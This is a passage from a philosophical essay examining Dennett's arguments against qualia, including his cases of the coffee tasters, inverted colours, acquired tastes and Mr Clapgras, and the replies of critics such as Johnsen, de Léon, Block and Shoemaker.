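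By itself, this is a weak objection to qualia. Scientists often measure the joint effect of a large cause and a small one without being able to separate them, and they don't conclude that the small one is unreal. The objection is stronger when Dennett applies the same reasoning to Chase himself. Chase's opinion about his qualia also results from both factors, and he can't look past that opinion to see how much each contributed. He also doesn't know the statistics on people like him. Dennett compares him to a man who feels feverish. Without a thermometer, the man doesn't know whether he has a fever or only feels as if he had one, even though the temperature is his own. Similarly, Chase knows that he used to like the coffee and no longer does, but until somebody tests him he can only guess what has changed and what has stayed the same.

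### The gradual recovery

A believer in qualia can still say that there is a fact about Chase's qualia and that a complete physiology would reveal it. Dennett intends his next case to rule this out.

Suppose surgeons rewire the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty to him and salt tastes sour. At first he puts gravy on his ice cream, but he gradually adapts. Eventually he stops adding gravy, says that sugar is sweet, and performs on every test exactly as he did before the operation. Does sugar taste to him the way it used to?

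Suppose also that physiologists know every detail of Chase's recovery, and have found that it took place in the process by which his brain compares today's tastes with remembered ones. Dennett says that two accounts still fit these facts. On the qualia-first account, sugar still gives Chase the salty quale, which his brain then compares with memory. Because his memories have shifted to match, he wrongly remembers that sugar always tasted like this and notices nothing odd. On the memory-first account, the brain makes the comparison before any quale appears. The adjusted comparison now turns the abnormal signal from his tongue into the old sweet quale, so sugar really does taste to him as it used to.

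The physiologists can say which part of the process changed, but that doesn't tell them where in it the qualia appear. Chase can't tell them either, because he would say the same things on both accounts. They also have a reason not to ask him, since they turned to physiology to check his opinion.

Dennett claims there will always be at least two such accounts, whatever the physiology turns out to be. This seems too strong. If Chase's nerves had grown back along their old routes, everything in his head would be as it was before, and hardly anyone would suspect that sugar still tasted salty to him. The case works only if the recovery left the original damage in place and compensated for it at a later stage of processing.

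Irvine and Sprevak imagine Lara, who wakes after secret surgery to find that blue things look yellow. They give her a completed neuroscience and full scans of her brain from before and after the operation. Suppose the scans show that the surgeons altered only her memory system. She can conclude that her qualia are unchanged only if qualia come before memory in the sequence of brain events. If they come after it, the change to her memory system could also have changed her qualia. So she can't tell from the scans whether her qualia changed until she knows where in the sequence they occur, and a better scanner would not show her that. Matching people's reports to events in their brains would not show it either, because Lara's reports are what the case puts in doubt, and people who have not had surgery would give the same reports whether qualia come before or after memory.

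De Léon finds the memory-first account odd, and invents a juggler called Jonas to show why. Jonas can juggle twenty-eight balls that differ only in colour. After surgery, his brain compares each incoming signal with his memories before he experiences any colour. When he picks up a ball, only its colour could determine which remembered ball his brain should compare it with, and he has not yet experienced that colour. De Léon suspects that the balls would keep changing colour for Jonas in mid-air until he dropped them all. If so, altered qualia and altered memories would have different symptoms, and tests could distinguish them.

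The objection assumes that the brain looks up a particular memory for each ball. A brain could instead store a fixed rule for converting incoming signals, learned from past experience, and then each ball would keep a steady colour. De Léon allows that somebody might adjust the story in some such way. Dennett (1993), replying to several critics in *The Message is: There is no Medium*, also makes memory part of perception from the start. Seeing something move depends on keeping a trace of where it was a moment ago, and the coloured after-image that follows a bright light is in a sense an effect of memory too. This conflicts with our tendency to think that memory only stores experiences after we have had them. If perception involves something like memory at every stage, nobody can safely say that qualia come before memory.

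In the same reply, Dennett says that one account could be right and the other wrong only if the brain had a special medium, such that information becomes conscious when it arrives there and not before. The psychologist Bruce Mangan had suggested such a medium, without saying which neural tissue it consists of. If it exists, Chase's qualia are whatever is going on in it, and one account can be right. Dennett denies that it exists, and concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether someone's qualia, as distinct from their reactions, are inverted. The story of Chase's recovery shows only that nobody could tell which account was true. Dennett's conclusion also depends on his own theory of consciousness, which denies that the brain has such a medium.

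Dennett applies the point to Shoemaker's case of a woman who undergoes colour surgery and then adapts. He supposes that Shoemaker might say some colours would look strange to her at first and that the strangeness would wear off. He then asks what grounds Shoemaker could give for saying that the strangeness doesn't wear off simply because her qualia are reverting.

### The dilemma

Dennett never sets the argument out in premises, and says that the paradox he is building is not a formal one. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

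1. A claim that someone's qualia have changed, or have stayed the same, either has consequences that tests of behaviour or physiology could detect, or has none.
2. If it has such consequences, science can test it. The person's own opinion is one piece of evidence and has no special authority.
3. If it has none, the person would think, say and do the same things whether it was true or false, so the person cannot tell either.
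4. So, either way, people do not know directly whether their qualia have changed.
5. Qualia, as philosophers have traditionally described them, are properties that people know directly.
6. So nothing fits the traditional description of qualia.

The argument depends most on its third premise. If a person noticed a difference in their qualia, the noticing would have effects. They could mention the difference, hesitate over it or lie about it, and each of these would show up in their behaviour or their brain. A difference that no possible test could detect must therefore leave the person's own judgements unchanged. So the premise does not confuse what outsiders can detect with what the person can detect, although it can seem to. Anyone who rejects the premise has to say that people can be aware of something that makes no difference to what they judge.

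Physiological evidence can refute only claims that have detectable consequences. If researchers examined Sanborn's taste buds and found nothing wrong with them, he would have a good reason to withdraw his story. But no experiment in the paper, real or imagined, refutes the claim that sugar still tastes salty to the recovered Chase. Dennett says that nobody, including Chase, could have a reason to believe that claim. So he relies on a philosophical argument, rather than a scientific refutation, to persuade people to give up undetectable inverted qualia. His critics suspect that this argument depends on verificationism.

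The physiologists in Dennett's story offer believers in qualia a compromise in which "qualia" would refer to some family of properties that the physiologists can detect and that matters to their theory of taste. If Chase and Sanborn complain that this is not what they meant, the physiologists answer that they can't support either man's claim unless he gives up his own concept of qualia. Dennett himself would rather drop the word. He also thinks there may be something wrong with separating a taste from the reactions to it, and he argues for this with the cases of an experienced beer drinker and a pill that cures a loathing for cauliflower.

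Many philosophers who believe in qualia now avoid the fifth premise. They claim only that there is something it is like to have an experience, not that this is private, intrinsic, indescribable or directly known. Keith Frankish calls these more modest properties "diet qualia". Irvine and Sprevak have rebuilt the argument to deal with them. They first use Lara to argue that nobody can know which quale they have. They then argue that something whose effects nobody could ever distinguish from those of memory adds nothing to our picture of the world, so we should leave it out. They admit that a believer could keep diet qualia anyway, but say this looks more like dogma than a reasoned view.

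Even Dennett's supporters have not thought the argument conclusive. The philosopher Don Ross said that Dennett had converted him to the view that qualia do not exist. But in *Quining Qualia Quine's Way* (1993), Ross didn't quite claim to have found a sound argument for that view, and he admitted that he had often wished qualia dead and so had been "an easy mark". Dennett wasn't satisfied with his own paper either. Three years after publishing it, he wrote in *Consciousness Explained* that he had tried to untangle the subject before and now thought it better to begin again almost from scratch.

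### "Yes and no"

Dennett compares inverted qualia with upside-down vision when he says that inversion is impossible in one sense and possible in another. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view of the world upside down. People who wear such lenses blunder about at first, but adapt well within several days. If they are then asked whether they have turned their visual field the right way up again, or left it upside down and turned the rest of their mind over to match, Dennett thinks that they needn't have an answer, and that we shouldn't insist there must be one. On his view, a visual field is the right way up if its owner reaches up for high things and down for low ones. Someone who thought that it also had an "up" that doesn't depend on what its owner does would have to wonder whether some other people see everything upside down and are used to it.

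Dennett thinks the same about colours. Someone could wake to find that grass looks red if surgeons had rearranged enough of what each colour reminds the person of, how it makes them feel and what they are inclined to call it. We could test for such an inversion in the usual ways. But he rules out a reversal of colours that is separate from all these reactions, which he compares to a visual field that is upside down in itself.

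The comparison is less convincing for colour than for direction. The words "up" and "down" are closely tied to reaching, falling and pouring, so it is natural to think that seeing things the right way up involves nothing more. Seeing red is not so obviously tied to any one action. Dennett replies that if one property of experience turns out to consist in reactions, somebody should explain why colour has to be different.

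Johnsen (1997), in *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness*, suggests another way to interpret people who have adapted to the spectacles and won't answer the question. Their brains might be constructing a visual world out of entirely new materials, making it too different from the old one to compare directly. On this view, the question about up and down fails for that reason, and both experiences could still have qualities of their own.

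### Johnsen's fallible observer

Johnsen also objects to the way Dennett describes his opponents. Johnsen defines "quale theory" as the view that perception normally gives rise to particular, personal, subjective sensory qualities. This view is compatible with people being wrong about those qualities. A quale theorist can accept everything Dennett says about Chase's fallibility and still think that coffee tastes some particular way to Chase, whatever Chase believes about it.

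Dennett regards this position as absurd because, he says, it creates a category of the "objectively subjective", in which things could seem a certain way to you without also seeming to seem so. Johnsen replies that this is a caricature. According to the fallible quale theorist, things may not seem to us the way we *judge* that they seem. Whether they can also fail to seem to seem that way is a further, more obscure question.

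If Johnsen is right, the fifth premise is false of at least some believers in qualia, and the dilemma doesn't apply to them. But their position is weaker than the traditional one. If people can be wrong about their qualia, their reports no longer show that anything is left over once testing is complete. Johnsen notes that quale theory, as defined, is compatible with qualia being physical or functional properties, so someone could accept the theory and agree with Dennett that science can discover everything about how coffee tastes to Chase. Johnsen believes something stronger, and had defended the strict privacy of qualia a few years earlier.

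Johnsen and de Léon both reject another part of Dennett's case, about patients with brain damage. One man could see colours only in the right half of his visual field and said everything on the left looked grey. Another could sort colours without a mistake but could not name the ones he saw, and had no idea that anything was wrong. Dennett asks which of these people have lost qualia. He found that some philosophers were certain of the answer in each case but disagreed loudly with one another, while others began to doubt whether they knew what "qualia" meant. He takes this as evidence that the concept is in disarray.

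De Léon answers that we form our intuitions about experience in ordinary life, and should expect them to fail in extraordinary cases. Knowing how people behave in a department store on a normal Monday is real knowledge, even though it won't help when the store is on fire. Johnsen thinks it is a mistake to demand that a theory of qualia help explain particular disorders, and compares this demand to an argument the philosopher Paul Churchland used against beliefs and desires. These are fair replies to the charge that the concept of qualia is useless, since most concepts leave some cases unsettled. They work less well for anyone who thinks qualia are directly known, because then the patients, at least, should have been able to settle the matter, and they could not.

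### Is memory to blame?

The most common answer to Dennett is that he has shown only that memory is unreliable. Lara and Chase can't be sure whether their qualia today match those of last week or six years ago, because they may be misremembering, but it doesn't follow that they are wrong about today's. De Léon argues that direct knowledge was supposed to mean that a person is aware of a present quale without having to infer it, and that the quale is exactly as it seems. Nobody should have claimed that people can't make mistakes when they compare experiences from different times, since people misremember their experiences even without neurosurgery.

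De Léon accepts the premise that people do not know directly whether their qualia have *changed*, but he denies that this conflicts with the claim that they know directly what their qualia *are*.

People often tell Dennett that they still know, in a special way, how it is with them right now. He replies that if absolutely nothing follows from this knowledge, there is no point in claiming to have it. Chase can't use it to tell whether his qualia or his standards have changed, or even to rule out that he is in Sanborn's position, which is one of the things he most wants to be right about. Dennett compares the claim to Wittgenstein's example of a man who insists that he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. The man can't be wrong because he hasn't made a claim that could be false.

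Dennett also considers making people infallible about their qualia by definition. We could say that someone has a certain quale if and only if they judge that they have it. Their judgement would then create the quale, just as Raskolnikov's hair is light brown because Dostoevsky wrote that it is, and nobody asks how Dostoevsky knew. But this makes a quale a kind of useful fiction, and believers in qualia want facts about qualia to be real enough to threaten functionalism.

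De Léon doesn't see why present acquaintance should have to explain what happened to Chase, since it was never supposed to tell anybody why an experience had changed. He suspects that Dennett finds it empty only because of a leaning towards verificationism. This seems right as far as it goes, since knowledge can be real without answering every question someone might ask. But the reply creates a problem for the inverted-qualia hypothesis. To say that qualia are inverted is to compare them with another person's, or with one's own at another time. If direct knowledge extends only to the present moment of a single mind, nobody can know directly whether an inversion has happened. The victim of the overnight surgery was supposed to make the hypothesis respectable by attesting to the inversion from direct knowledge, which is impossible on de Léon's defence.

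Dennett later made the same argument with cases in which almost no time passes. In *Sweet Dreams* (2005) he used change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a scene when something briefly masks them. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, gives the example of a street scene on a screen in which one car turns from red to green during a flicker. You would expect to notice, but you probably wouldn't. Did your colour qualia change when the car did? If you say yes, your qualia changed without your knowing it. If you say that they changed only when you noticed, you make them depend on your own judgement. If you say that you don't know, you have lost your special authority over them. A defender of present acquaintance will probably say yes, and add that you were directly acquainted first with red and then with green but failed to compare them. That reply is consistent,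 but it implies that someone can be directly acquainted with green while sincerely believing that nothing has changed since they were seeing red.

Irvine and Sprevak raise a better objection to their own version of the argument. Someone looking at a mountain sees green grass, grey rock and blue sky all at once. They can tell that these colours look different, and which look more alike, without remembering any earlier experience. So people do seem to know something about their present qualia, and this knowledge isn't empty in the way Dennett complains of, because it could be wrong and it affects what they say and do.

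It is less clear that it helps with inversion. Invert and Nonvert would both say that the grass looks different from the sky, and they would agree about which colours are similar, because swapping every hue for its opposite preserves the distances between hues. Each of them knows this pattern of differences from a single glance. Dennett can accept that they know it, since telling colours apart is a reactive disposition that anyone can test. But to know which of the two sets of colours they have, they would need to know something beyond the pattern. Qualia realists think that each of them does know it, just by looking at the grass and thinking that it looks like *this*. Dennett answers, as with the torn Jell-O box, that "this" only picks out the person's own response to grass.

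## Dennett's claim that reactions make up the experience

Even if nobody could ever find a private residue, one might still exist, so it would not follow that reactions are all there is to an experience. Dennett takes this further step by asking whether a taste and a person's reactions to it were ever two separate things.

Dennett begins with Chase, the coffee taster who thinks the taste of the coffee has not changed but no longer likes it. Chase talks as if he could put all his reactions aside and attend to the taste alone. But recognising the taste as the old one is also a reaction, so he has put aside only the dislike. In Dennett's story, Chase's wife tells him not to be silly, because adding the dislike changes the experience. The more Chase thinks about it, the more he agrees with her.

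### Beer and cauliflower

People often call beer an acquired taste, and Dennett asks which taste they acquire. He imagines an experienced drinker who says it can't be the taste of the first sip, because nobody could like that. If beer had kept tasting that way to him, he would have given it up. If his first sip had tasted the way beer tastes to him now, he would have loved it at once and had nothing to acquire. On this view, drinkers come to enjoy beer because it starts to taste different to them, not because they learn to like the taste of the first sip.

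Dennett thinks this refutes the traditional view of qualia. If enjoying a taste is any part of what the taste is, then the taste changes whenever the enjoyment does. The taste then depends on how the drinker responds, so it is a relational property, but qualia were supposed to be intrinsic.

The drinker's speech does not show that reactions make up the experience. He claims that the same taste would have brought the same enjoyment. That would be true if enjoyment were part of the taste, but also if the taste were a separate thing that reliably caused the enjoyment. Sanborn, who blames his qualia and not his standards, could make the same speech. Dennett reaches his conclusion by adding that enjoying the taste *guarantees* that it is a new one. A believer in qualia can deny this and still accept everything the drinker reports.

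In *Consciousness Explained* Dennett adds other drinkers, who insist that beer tastes the way it always did and that they now like that very taste. Both groups could be right about themselves. Practice may have reshaped one drinker's quality space, so that beers that once seemed alike now seem different. Another drinker's space may have kept its shape while the "evaluation function" over it, which sets which regions count as good or bad, changed. Testers could look for the difference by asking each drinker to compare many beers, and they might find that some drinkers are wrong about themselves. But Dennett thinks the tests could show that a drinker is right only if we first agree that "the way it tastes" refers to some set of reactive dispositions.

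In Dennett's "cauliflower cure" thought experiment, someone offers him, a cauliflower hater, a pill that is supposed to leave its taste exactly as it was but make him like it. He suspects the offer contradicts itself, but he takes the pill and instantly comes to like cauliflower. He can't say whether the pill changed the taste or only his attitude to it. The taste is "(sort of) the same", since cauliflower has not started to taste like chocolate cake, but the experience is so different that he is reluctant to say it tastes the way it used to.

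Dennett calls this choice the heart of his case. He asks readers whether they had always meant "that taste" to include their liking or disliking of it. Many find the answer isn't obvious, or complain that he is splitting what they had thought of as one thing. He takes this as a further sign that the everyday idea of how things seem is confused.

This is good evidence about the everyday idea, but weaker evidence about experience. A shopper may never have considered whether "the price" includes tax, but there is still an amount before tax. The pill example does show that a person can know his experience has changed without having a settled view about whether the taste has. That is awkward for anyone who thinks that people find their qualia already separated from their reactions when they look inward.

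### The bitter substance

Dennett takes his next example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who used it in 1965. The chemical phenol-thio-urea tastes very bitter to some people and of nothing to others, depending on their genes. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett says that three-quarters of humanity find it bitter, but in *Consciousness Explained* he says one-quarter. The first figure is much closer to the truth, but the argument works with either.

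Suppose a government stopped everyone who can taste the chemical from having children. Within a few generations, the chemical would be as tasteless as water. If the government stopped the non-tasters instead, the chemical would become as bitter as anything in the world. Neither policy would change the chemical itself, so its bitterness depends on who is around to taste it and is not an intrinsic property.

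However, the example concerns the bitterness of a substance, not the experience of a person who tastes it. Breeding out the tasters changes which people exist, but the last taster would still find phenol-thio-urea as bitter as her grandmother did. A believer in qualia can therefore accept the example and say that the intrinsic quality is in the taster. There even seems to be a reason to say this, because if "bitter" means "has *that* effect on normal people", something must make that effect different from the effect of sour things.

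Dennett expects this move and calls it seductive. People learn that colour and taste are not intrinsic to objects, feel that something has to be intrinsic, and so move it into the head. He asks why the effect in the head couldn't differ from other effects through its own relations. A ten-dollar bill has value because people are ready to accept it, even if an American tourist who asks what something costs "in real money" feels as though dollars had value in themselves. An economist can explain the bill's value without anything of intrinsic value. The effect of bitter things might likewise differ from that of sour things in what it leads a person to notice, compare and do. This answers the argument that there must be an intrinsic quality, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.

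### "Just those complexes of dispositions"

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett argues with Otto, an imaginary critic who seems to see a glowing pink ring where there isn't one. Otto says that his pink quale is the way the ring looks to him at this moment, apart from all his dispositions, associations and future actions. Dennett replies: "What qualia are, Otto, are just those complexes of dispositions." On Dennett's view, what the experience is like for Otto is the sum of all the reactive dispositions, innate and learned, that this pattern of stimulation triggers in his nervous system. When Otto says "this is my quale", he is referring to this complex, though he takes it to be a simple, private property.

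This sounds like a retreat from Dennett's flat denial, three years earlier, that qualia exist. But in a note to the earlier paper, he treats the difference as mostly tactical. A materialist can tell people either that the thing they believe in does not exist, or that it exists but is nothing like what they thought.

Dennett also has to explain why an experience made up of many dispositions to react should seem simple. He asks readers to pluck the low E string of a guitar. Most people hear one plain guitar sound. Readers then pluck the string again while lightly touching it over the octave fret, which produces a purer note an octave higher. When they next pluck the open string, they can hear the higher note inside the sound. That note was there the first time, and the sound's pattern of such overtones is how they recognized it as a guitar's rather than a lute's. So a sound can seem to have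 no parts only because the listener can't yet tell them apart. But discovering more structure in a sound doesn't show that hearing it consists of dispositions.

Dennett uses snakes to argue against explaining reactions by qualia. Someone might say that a snake produces a "yuckiness" quale and that people recoil from the quale. Dennett compares this to saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, which only names what needs explaining. He proposes instead that evolution gave the primate nervous system biases that release adrenaline and call up thoughts of danger, and that human culture has since elaborated these biases. Biologists can check the details of such an explanation. Dennett mentions, for instance, a report that laboratory-raised bonobos, unlike chimpanzees, show no innate dislike of snakes.

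Otto objects that he could keep all his present dispositions to react to green while having the quale he now has for red. Dennett challenges him to describe a case in which this clearly happens. The overnight surgery isn't such a case, because it changes your reactions along with your colours. If you play basketball for the Boston Celtics, for example, you start passing to the men in red. A second team of surgeons could restore your reactions by undoing the first team's work further along the optic nerve, but that would restore your original qualia too. To change only the qualia, they would have to operate at a point after the colours had become conscious and before you had begun to react to them. Dennett thinks there is no such point, because the brain processes colour along many partly independent paths at once.

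A believer in qualia may say that you would slowly adapt until your reactions were normal and only the colours remained inverted. Dennett asks you to suppose that a certain blue used to remind you of a car you once crashed, so you avoided things of that shade. Just after the operation, those things look yellow and you don't avoid them. Once you have fully adapted, they remind you of the crash and you avoid them again. He then asks whether the car you remember and the thing in front of you now both seem yellow to you, or both seem blue. You call both blue without hesitating, and you can't tell from how the thing looks whether the car looked that way when you crashed it.

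Dennett ends by arguing that if there is nothing to qualia beyond dispositions to react, it is "self-contradictory" to talk of keeping the qualia fixed while changing the dispositions. This conditional is correct, but Otto denies that qualia are only dispositions. Dennett says he plans in this chapter to remove the motive for believing in qualia before dealing with attempts to prove that they exist. Whether he succeeds depends on how well dispositions can explain the strong impression that there is something more.

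### Why a baby seems cute

Dennett (2015), in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, tried to explain that impression using a model from David Hume's account of cause and effect. Hume thought that after seeing one kind of event followed by another many times, we expect the second whenever we see the first, and that we mistake this expectation for something we can see in the events themselves.

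Dennett combined this with the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and registers an error when it is wrong. We expect a cup to hold liquid and a door to open, and we also have expectations about ourselves. Someone who looks at a baby has urges to cuddle it, protect it and coo over it, and expects to have them. When the urges come as expected, the brain registers no error and takes this to confirm its expectation that the baby is cute. Dennett says that to experience a baby as cute is to produce these expectations and have them met. A creature with the urges but without the expectations might look after its young perfectly well, but it could not point to, think about or mention cuteness.

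On this account, people usually have the order wrong when they think they want to cuddle the baby because it is cute. Dennett adds that they make the same mistake about the sweetness of honey and the funniness of jokes. He illustrates how hard it is to check the order by introspection with a story about Ned Block, the philosopher who helped to turn inverted qualia against functionalism. Block had taken a test in which words flashed on the left or right of a screen, and told Dennett that the words on the left had looked blurry. Dennett asked whether they had been hard to read because they were blurry, or had seemed blurry because they were hard to read. Block couldn't tell. Like most people, he processes language mainly in the left half of the brain, which receives the right side of the visual field, so Dennett thinks the difficulty very probably came first. The story is a good reason to distrust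 one's sense of the order, but one anecdote about blurred words can't show that judgement comes first in every experience.

Dennett did not explain why brains would mistake their own tendencies for properties of things. David Baßler, a philosopher in Mainz who wrote a commentary on the paper, suggested an evolutionary answer. Animals that compete for food benefit from predicting one another. It is simpler for a brain to represent an apple as having a property that attracts animals than to keep track of each animal's desires. Later, when these animals begin to communicate, each uses the same model to predict itself, so that it can hide or share what it is about to do. So they come to believe that they approach apples because apples are sweet. When science fails to find this property in the apple, people conclude that it must be inside themselves. Baßler admitted that this is in a sense only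 a just-so story, but Dennett welcomed nearly all of it.

Dennett objected to one point, the claim that babies have no objective features that make them cute. Rubies were red before any animal had colour vision, in the sense that a time traveller with normal sight would have seen them as red. But nobody could say which features count as redness or cuteness without mentioning the observers who respond to them.

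People also feel these urges, so a believer in qualia will object that Dennett has explained the quality of one experience by relying on the quality of another. Dennett would presumably explain the feeling of an urge in the same way, as expectations about further reactions. The paper puts "felt" in quotation marks but doesn't develop this explanation.

### Mr Clapgras

Colours look like the hardest test for this theory, because people have urges towards babies but nobody expects to behave in any particular way in front of navy blue. Dennett thinks people do react to colours but usually don't notice, and he invents a character called Mr Clapgras to make these reactions easier to see. The name comes from the Capgras delusion, in which people believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them.

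Dennett imagines a Mr Clapgras, who wakes up to find that his emotional responses to colours have moved 180 degrees round the colour circle. He still names and sorts colours correctly, but the world disgusts him, and food looks so terrible that he has to eat blindfolded. He calls shocking pink "shocking pink" but marvels at how badly the name fits. The sight of a fresh egg in a pan no longer makes him smile, and his neighbour's lime-green convertible no longer irritates him. Dennett argues that Clapgras's distress makes sense only if he notices that something is wrong, which means that he was expecting something else. Dennett concludes that ordinary people must have such expectations about colours all the time.

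The story makes it plausible that feelings contribute to how colours look. It also describes an inversion that anyone could detect, for example by watching Mr Clapgras eat. But most of the examples are reactions to coloured things, such as an egg, a car and a flag, and these reactions are too coarse to distinguish lime green from a very similar green. The dispositions involved in sorting and matching could distinguish them, and Mr Clapgras keeps those. A believer in qualia will say that he keeps his colour qualia too, and has merely stopped enjoying them. Dennett will say that Mr Clapgras has kept some of his dispositions and lost others, and that there is no further fact about whether the colours are the same. Both descriptions fit the story.

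### What explains the dispositions?

A glass is fragile because of how its molecules hold together. Philosophers call this structure the *categorical basis* of the glass's disposition to shatter, meaning a property that explains the disposition but is not itself a disposition. This suggests an objection to Dennett. People's ability to tell red from green and their different feelings about the two colors also need an explanation, and the natural one is that red and green look different.

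George Graham and Terry Horgan say that colour experience has an intrinsic character, which is distinct from our capacities to recognise and tell apart colours and is the basis for them. In *Sweet Dreams* Dennett replies that this is "just about backwards". He argues that the capacities produce the belief in an intrinsic character, and that introspection doesn't show anyone how the capacities work. He treats people's conviction that there is such a character as something for a theory to explain, not as proof.

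Dennett does not deny that dispositions have a basis. In *Quining Qualia* he says that the physical difference between imagining a purple cow and imagining a green cow might be a single zero or one in one of the brain's "registers", the small stores where a computer holds numbers. Everything the person is then disposed to say and do could follow from that digit. He doubts that this is what defenders of qualia have meant by "intrinsic". The digit is not itself purple, and an engineer could read it off the machine.

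In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett describes a machine that stores colours as numbers. To compare Santa Claus's suit with the stripes on the American flag, it subtracts 163 from 172 and rates Santa's red as somewhat deeper. Engineers could invert the whole code by using negative numbers, and the machine would compare colours as well as before. It might be unable to detect the change, but the engineers could measure the slightly different voltages in its memory.

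Dispositions need a basis, but that doesn't show that the basis is private or mysterious. Someone could still say that a quale is the basis. Two people whose brains coded colours in opposite ways would then have different qualia, even if their reactions matched perfectly. Someone who held this view would agree with Dennett that science could discover the difference, but not that reactions make up the experience. Dennett regards the choice of code as a by-product with no function, like the hum of a computer. That seems right for the machine, but he and the believer in qualia disagree about whether it is right for people.

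Dennett's view also has the drawback that if a quale is a set of dispositions, it does not explain the reactions that belong to it. In his own account, wiring and adrenaline explain the recoil from a snake. Saying that people recoil because they are disposed to recoil would be as empty as saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. On this view, nobody avoids cauliflower *because* of how it tastes, in the ordinary sense of those words. Dennett accepts this. He says that if qualia existed, they would be the effects of our judgements about them and not the causes.

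### Part of the experience, or all of it?

Someone could accept that liking is part of how beer tastes and still deny that the taste consists only of reactions. A brick's weight is relational, yet it depends partly on the brick's mass, which is intrinsic. The taste of beer might similarly depend partly on the drinker's enjoyment and partly on a quality that stays the same when the enjoyment changes. Dennett argues that if reactions contribute to an experience to any degree, its qualities are not intrinsic. That may be true of the whole experience, but part of it could still be intrinsic.

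Dennett's admission that the cauliflower tastes "sort of" the same seems to invite this reading, since something evidently stayed the same after he took the pill. He can reply that this was another set of reactions. He would still tell cauliflower from cake and still think it more like cabbage. He can give the same reply about any feature that a person notices, because noticing is itself a reaction. This makes his view very hard to refute with an example. But the examples can't establish it either, because a believer in qualia who thinks that they normally affect what people notice can redescribe each case just as easily.

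Physicists have good reason to believe in mass as well as weight, because when gravity changes, a brick's weight changes but the brick is still as hard to push. Dennett challenges anyone to do the same with a taste, by changing all the reactions to it and showing that some quality stays the same. If his arguments about Chase's memory are right, nobody can do this. To conclude that there is no such quality, he also needs the principle that we should not believe in an ingredient of experience that nobody could ever isolate. Anyone who rejects that principle can agree with everything the beer drinker says and still believe in qualia.

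## The case for qualia that dispositions do not exhaust

Ned Block (1995) thinks Dennett made his task easier by choosing what "qualia" meant. He objects that Dennett treats it as essential to qualia that they are not relational, that nobody can be wrong about their own, and that they have no scientific nature. Block blames this on letting "an opponent of qualia define the term". He thinks defenders should allow that people can be mistaken about their qualia and that science can investigate them. On his view, qualia might be brain states, and their scientific nature might even turn out to be relational.

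Block denies that a quale can be defined by what it does or by what it represents about the world. On his view, qualia are therefore more than dispositions, but not necessarily more than brain states. This position is harder to attack than the traditional one, and a realist who holds it can agree with Dennett that experiments might reveal inverted qualia. Realists disagree, however, about whether a hidden inversion is possible.

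### Likeness and the things that are alike

Sydney Shoemaker, in *Phenomenal Similarity* (1975), started from two ideas that seem to conflict. One is that our concept of a mental state such as pain involves its usual causes and effects. The other is that people are directly aware of how alike or different their experiences are, without knowing what causes them. Some philosophers had tried to keep both ideas by saying that a sensation is a pain because damage causes it and wincing follows, however it feels. On that view, a sensation exactly like your last toothache might be a tickle in somebody else, which Shoemaker expected nearly everyone to find paradoxical. He set pains aside in favour of colours, which seemed easier to invert, because he doubted that anyone could have a sensation just like pain without finding it unpleasant.

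Shoemaker's solution was to treat the likeness between experiences, which has effects, separately from the experiences that are alike. W. V. Quine had pointed out that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, and that it could never learn a habit without some inborn sense of which things are similar. Shoemaker connected this with a puzzle about reasoning from past cases to new ones. Nelson Goodman had made up the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Until that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue, but nobody should expect emeralds found later to be grue, since they would have to be blue. A green thing and a blue thing can also both be grue without resembling each other. Shoemaker thought these two facts went together, because things are genuinely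 alike in the respects we can rely on when we generalise. The vulture that pecks at a new odour because it has learned to peck at carrion is also generalising, so its pecks measure likeness.

In 1982 Shoemaker published "The Inverted Spectrum", which applied the idea to functionalism. Peter Ross explains in *Spectrum Inversion* that, for Shoemaker, a functionalist can define similarity and difference between experiences by their effects on what people believe and do. If two patches of colour look alike to you, you will tend to judge that they match and to mistake one for the other. But this defines only the relations between experiences. A complete list of which colours look alike would fit both Invert and Nonvert, just as a table of the distances between towns fits both a correct map and its mirror image. So a functionalist can explain what makes two qualia similar, but not which quale a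 person has. Shoemaker thought that an individual quale could be a neurophysiological property. If so, an inversion that never affected behaviour might still be detectable in the neurons.

Shoemaker gives a mild definition of qualia as the features by which experiences resemble and differ from each other qualitatively. It does not require qualia to be private or indescribable. Dennett replies that everything depends on what "qualitative" means. His visual states resemble one another in their physiology, but he assumes that such features do not count because, as Shoemaker told him in correspondence, they are not accessible to introspection. Some of his visual states also resemble one another in making him think about going to bed. He can introspect that resemblance, but he asks whether it is a quale. Dennett suspects that the definition leads back to private, indescribable properties.

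The point about physiology is awkward for anyone who also thinks qualia are physiological. Shoemaker can answer that people may be aware of a property without being aware that it is physiological, just as they could recognise water before anyone knew its chemistry. The bedtime example is easier to dismiss, since two scenes can both make a person sleepy without looking alike.

### From one morning to a whole life

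Shoemaker's argument for a complete inversion starts from Wittgenstein's man, who wakes to find that red things look blue. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Byrne sets out this sort of argument, which Block also uses, in four steps:

1. Someone's colour experience could become inverted overnight.
2. If so, this person could gradually go back to using colour words as everyone else does, while still remembering that tomatoes used to look different.
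3. If so, they could then forget how things used to look. From then on, they would behave exactly as if they had had amnesia and no inversion.
4. If so, someone could be inverted from birth, and nothing they said or did would reveal it.

Most people find the first step easy to imagine, and each of the others seems small. Amnesia appears to take away only memories, and it would be odd if forgetting how tomatoes used to look changed how they look now. In a longer version by Block, which Ross summarises, the process takes decades. You choose to have the surgery, and the next day ripe strawberries look green. After a few years you start calling them red to fit in, at first with effort and later without it, though you still say that they look the way green things used to. Only then does the amnesia occur. Block sees two advantages in this version. The subject's testimony supports the inversion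 for most of the story, and critics have to say where the story goes wrong.

Critics of the inverted qualia argument have attacked different steps. According to Block, Dennett rejects both the original inversion and the claim that it would survive adaptation, while others have attacked only the adaptation or only the amnesia. Block thinks the adaptation is the weakest point. People who adapt must change many of their responses to colours, and a functionalist can doubt that what it is like to see red would stay the same throughout. Dennett says in a note to *Quining Qualia* that there is "no good reason" to believe that the experience of Shoemaker's subject is systematically different from what it was before the operation. The subject may remember a difference, but Dennett has already argued that the memories could have changed instead.

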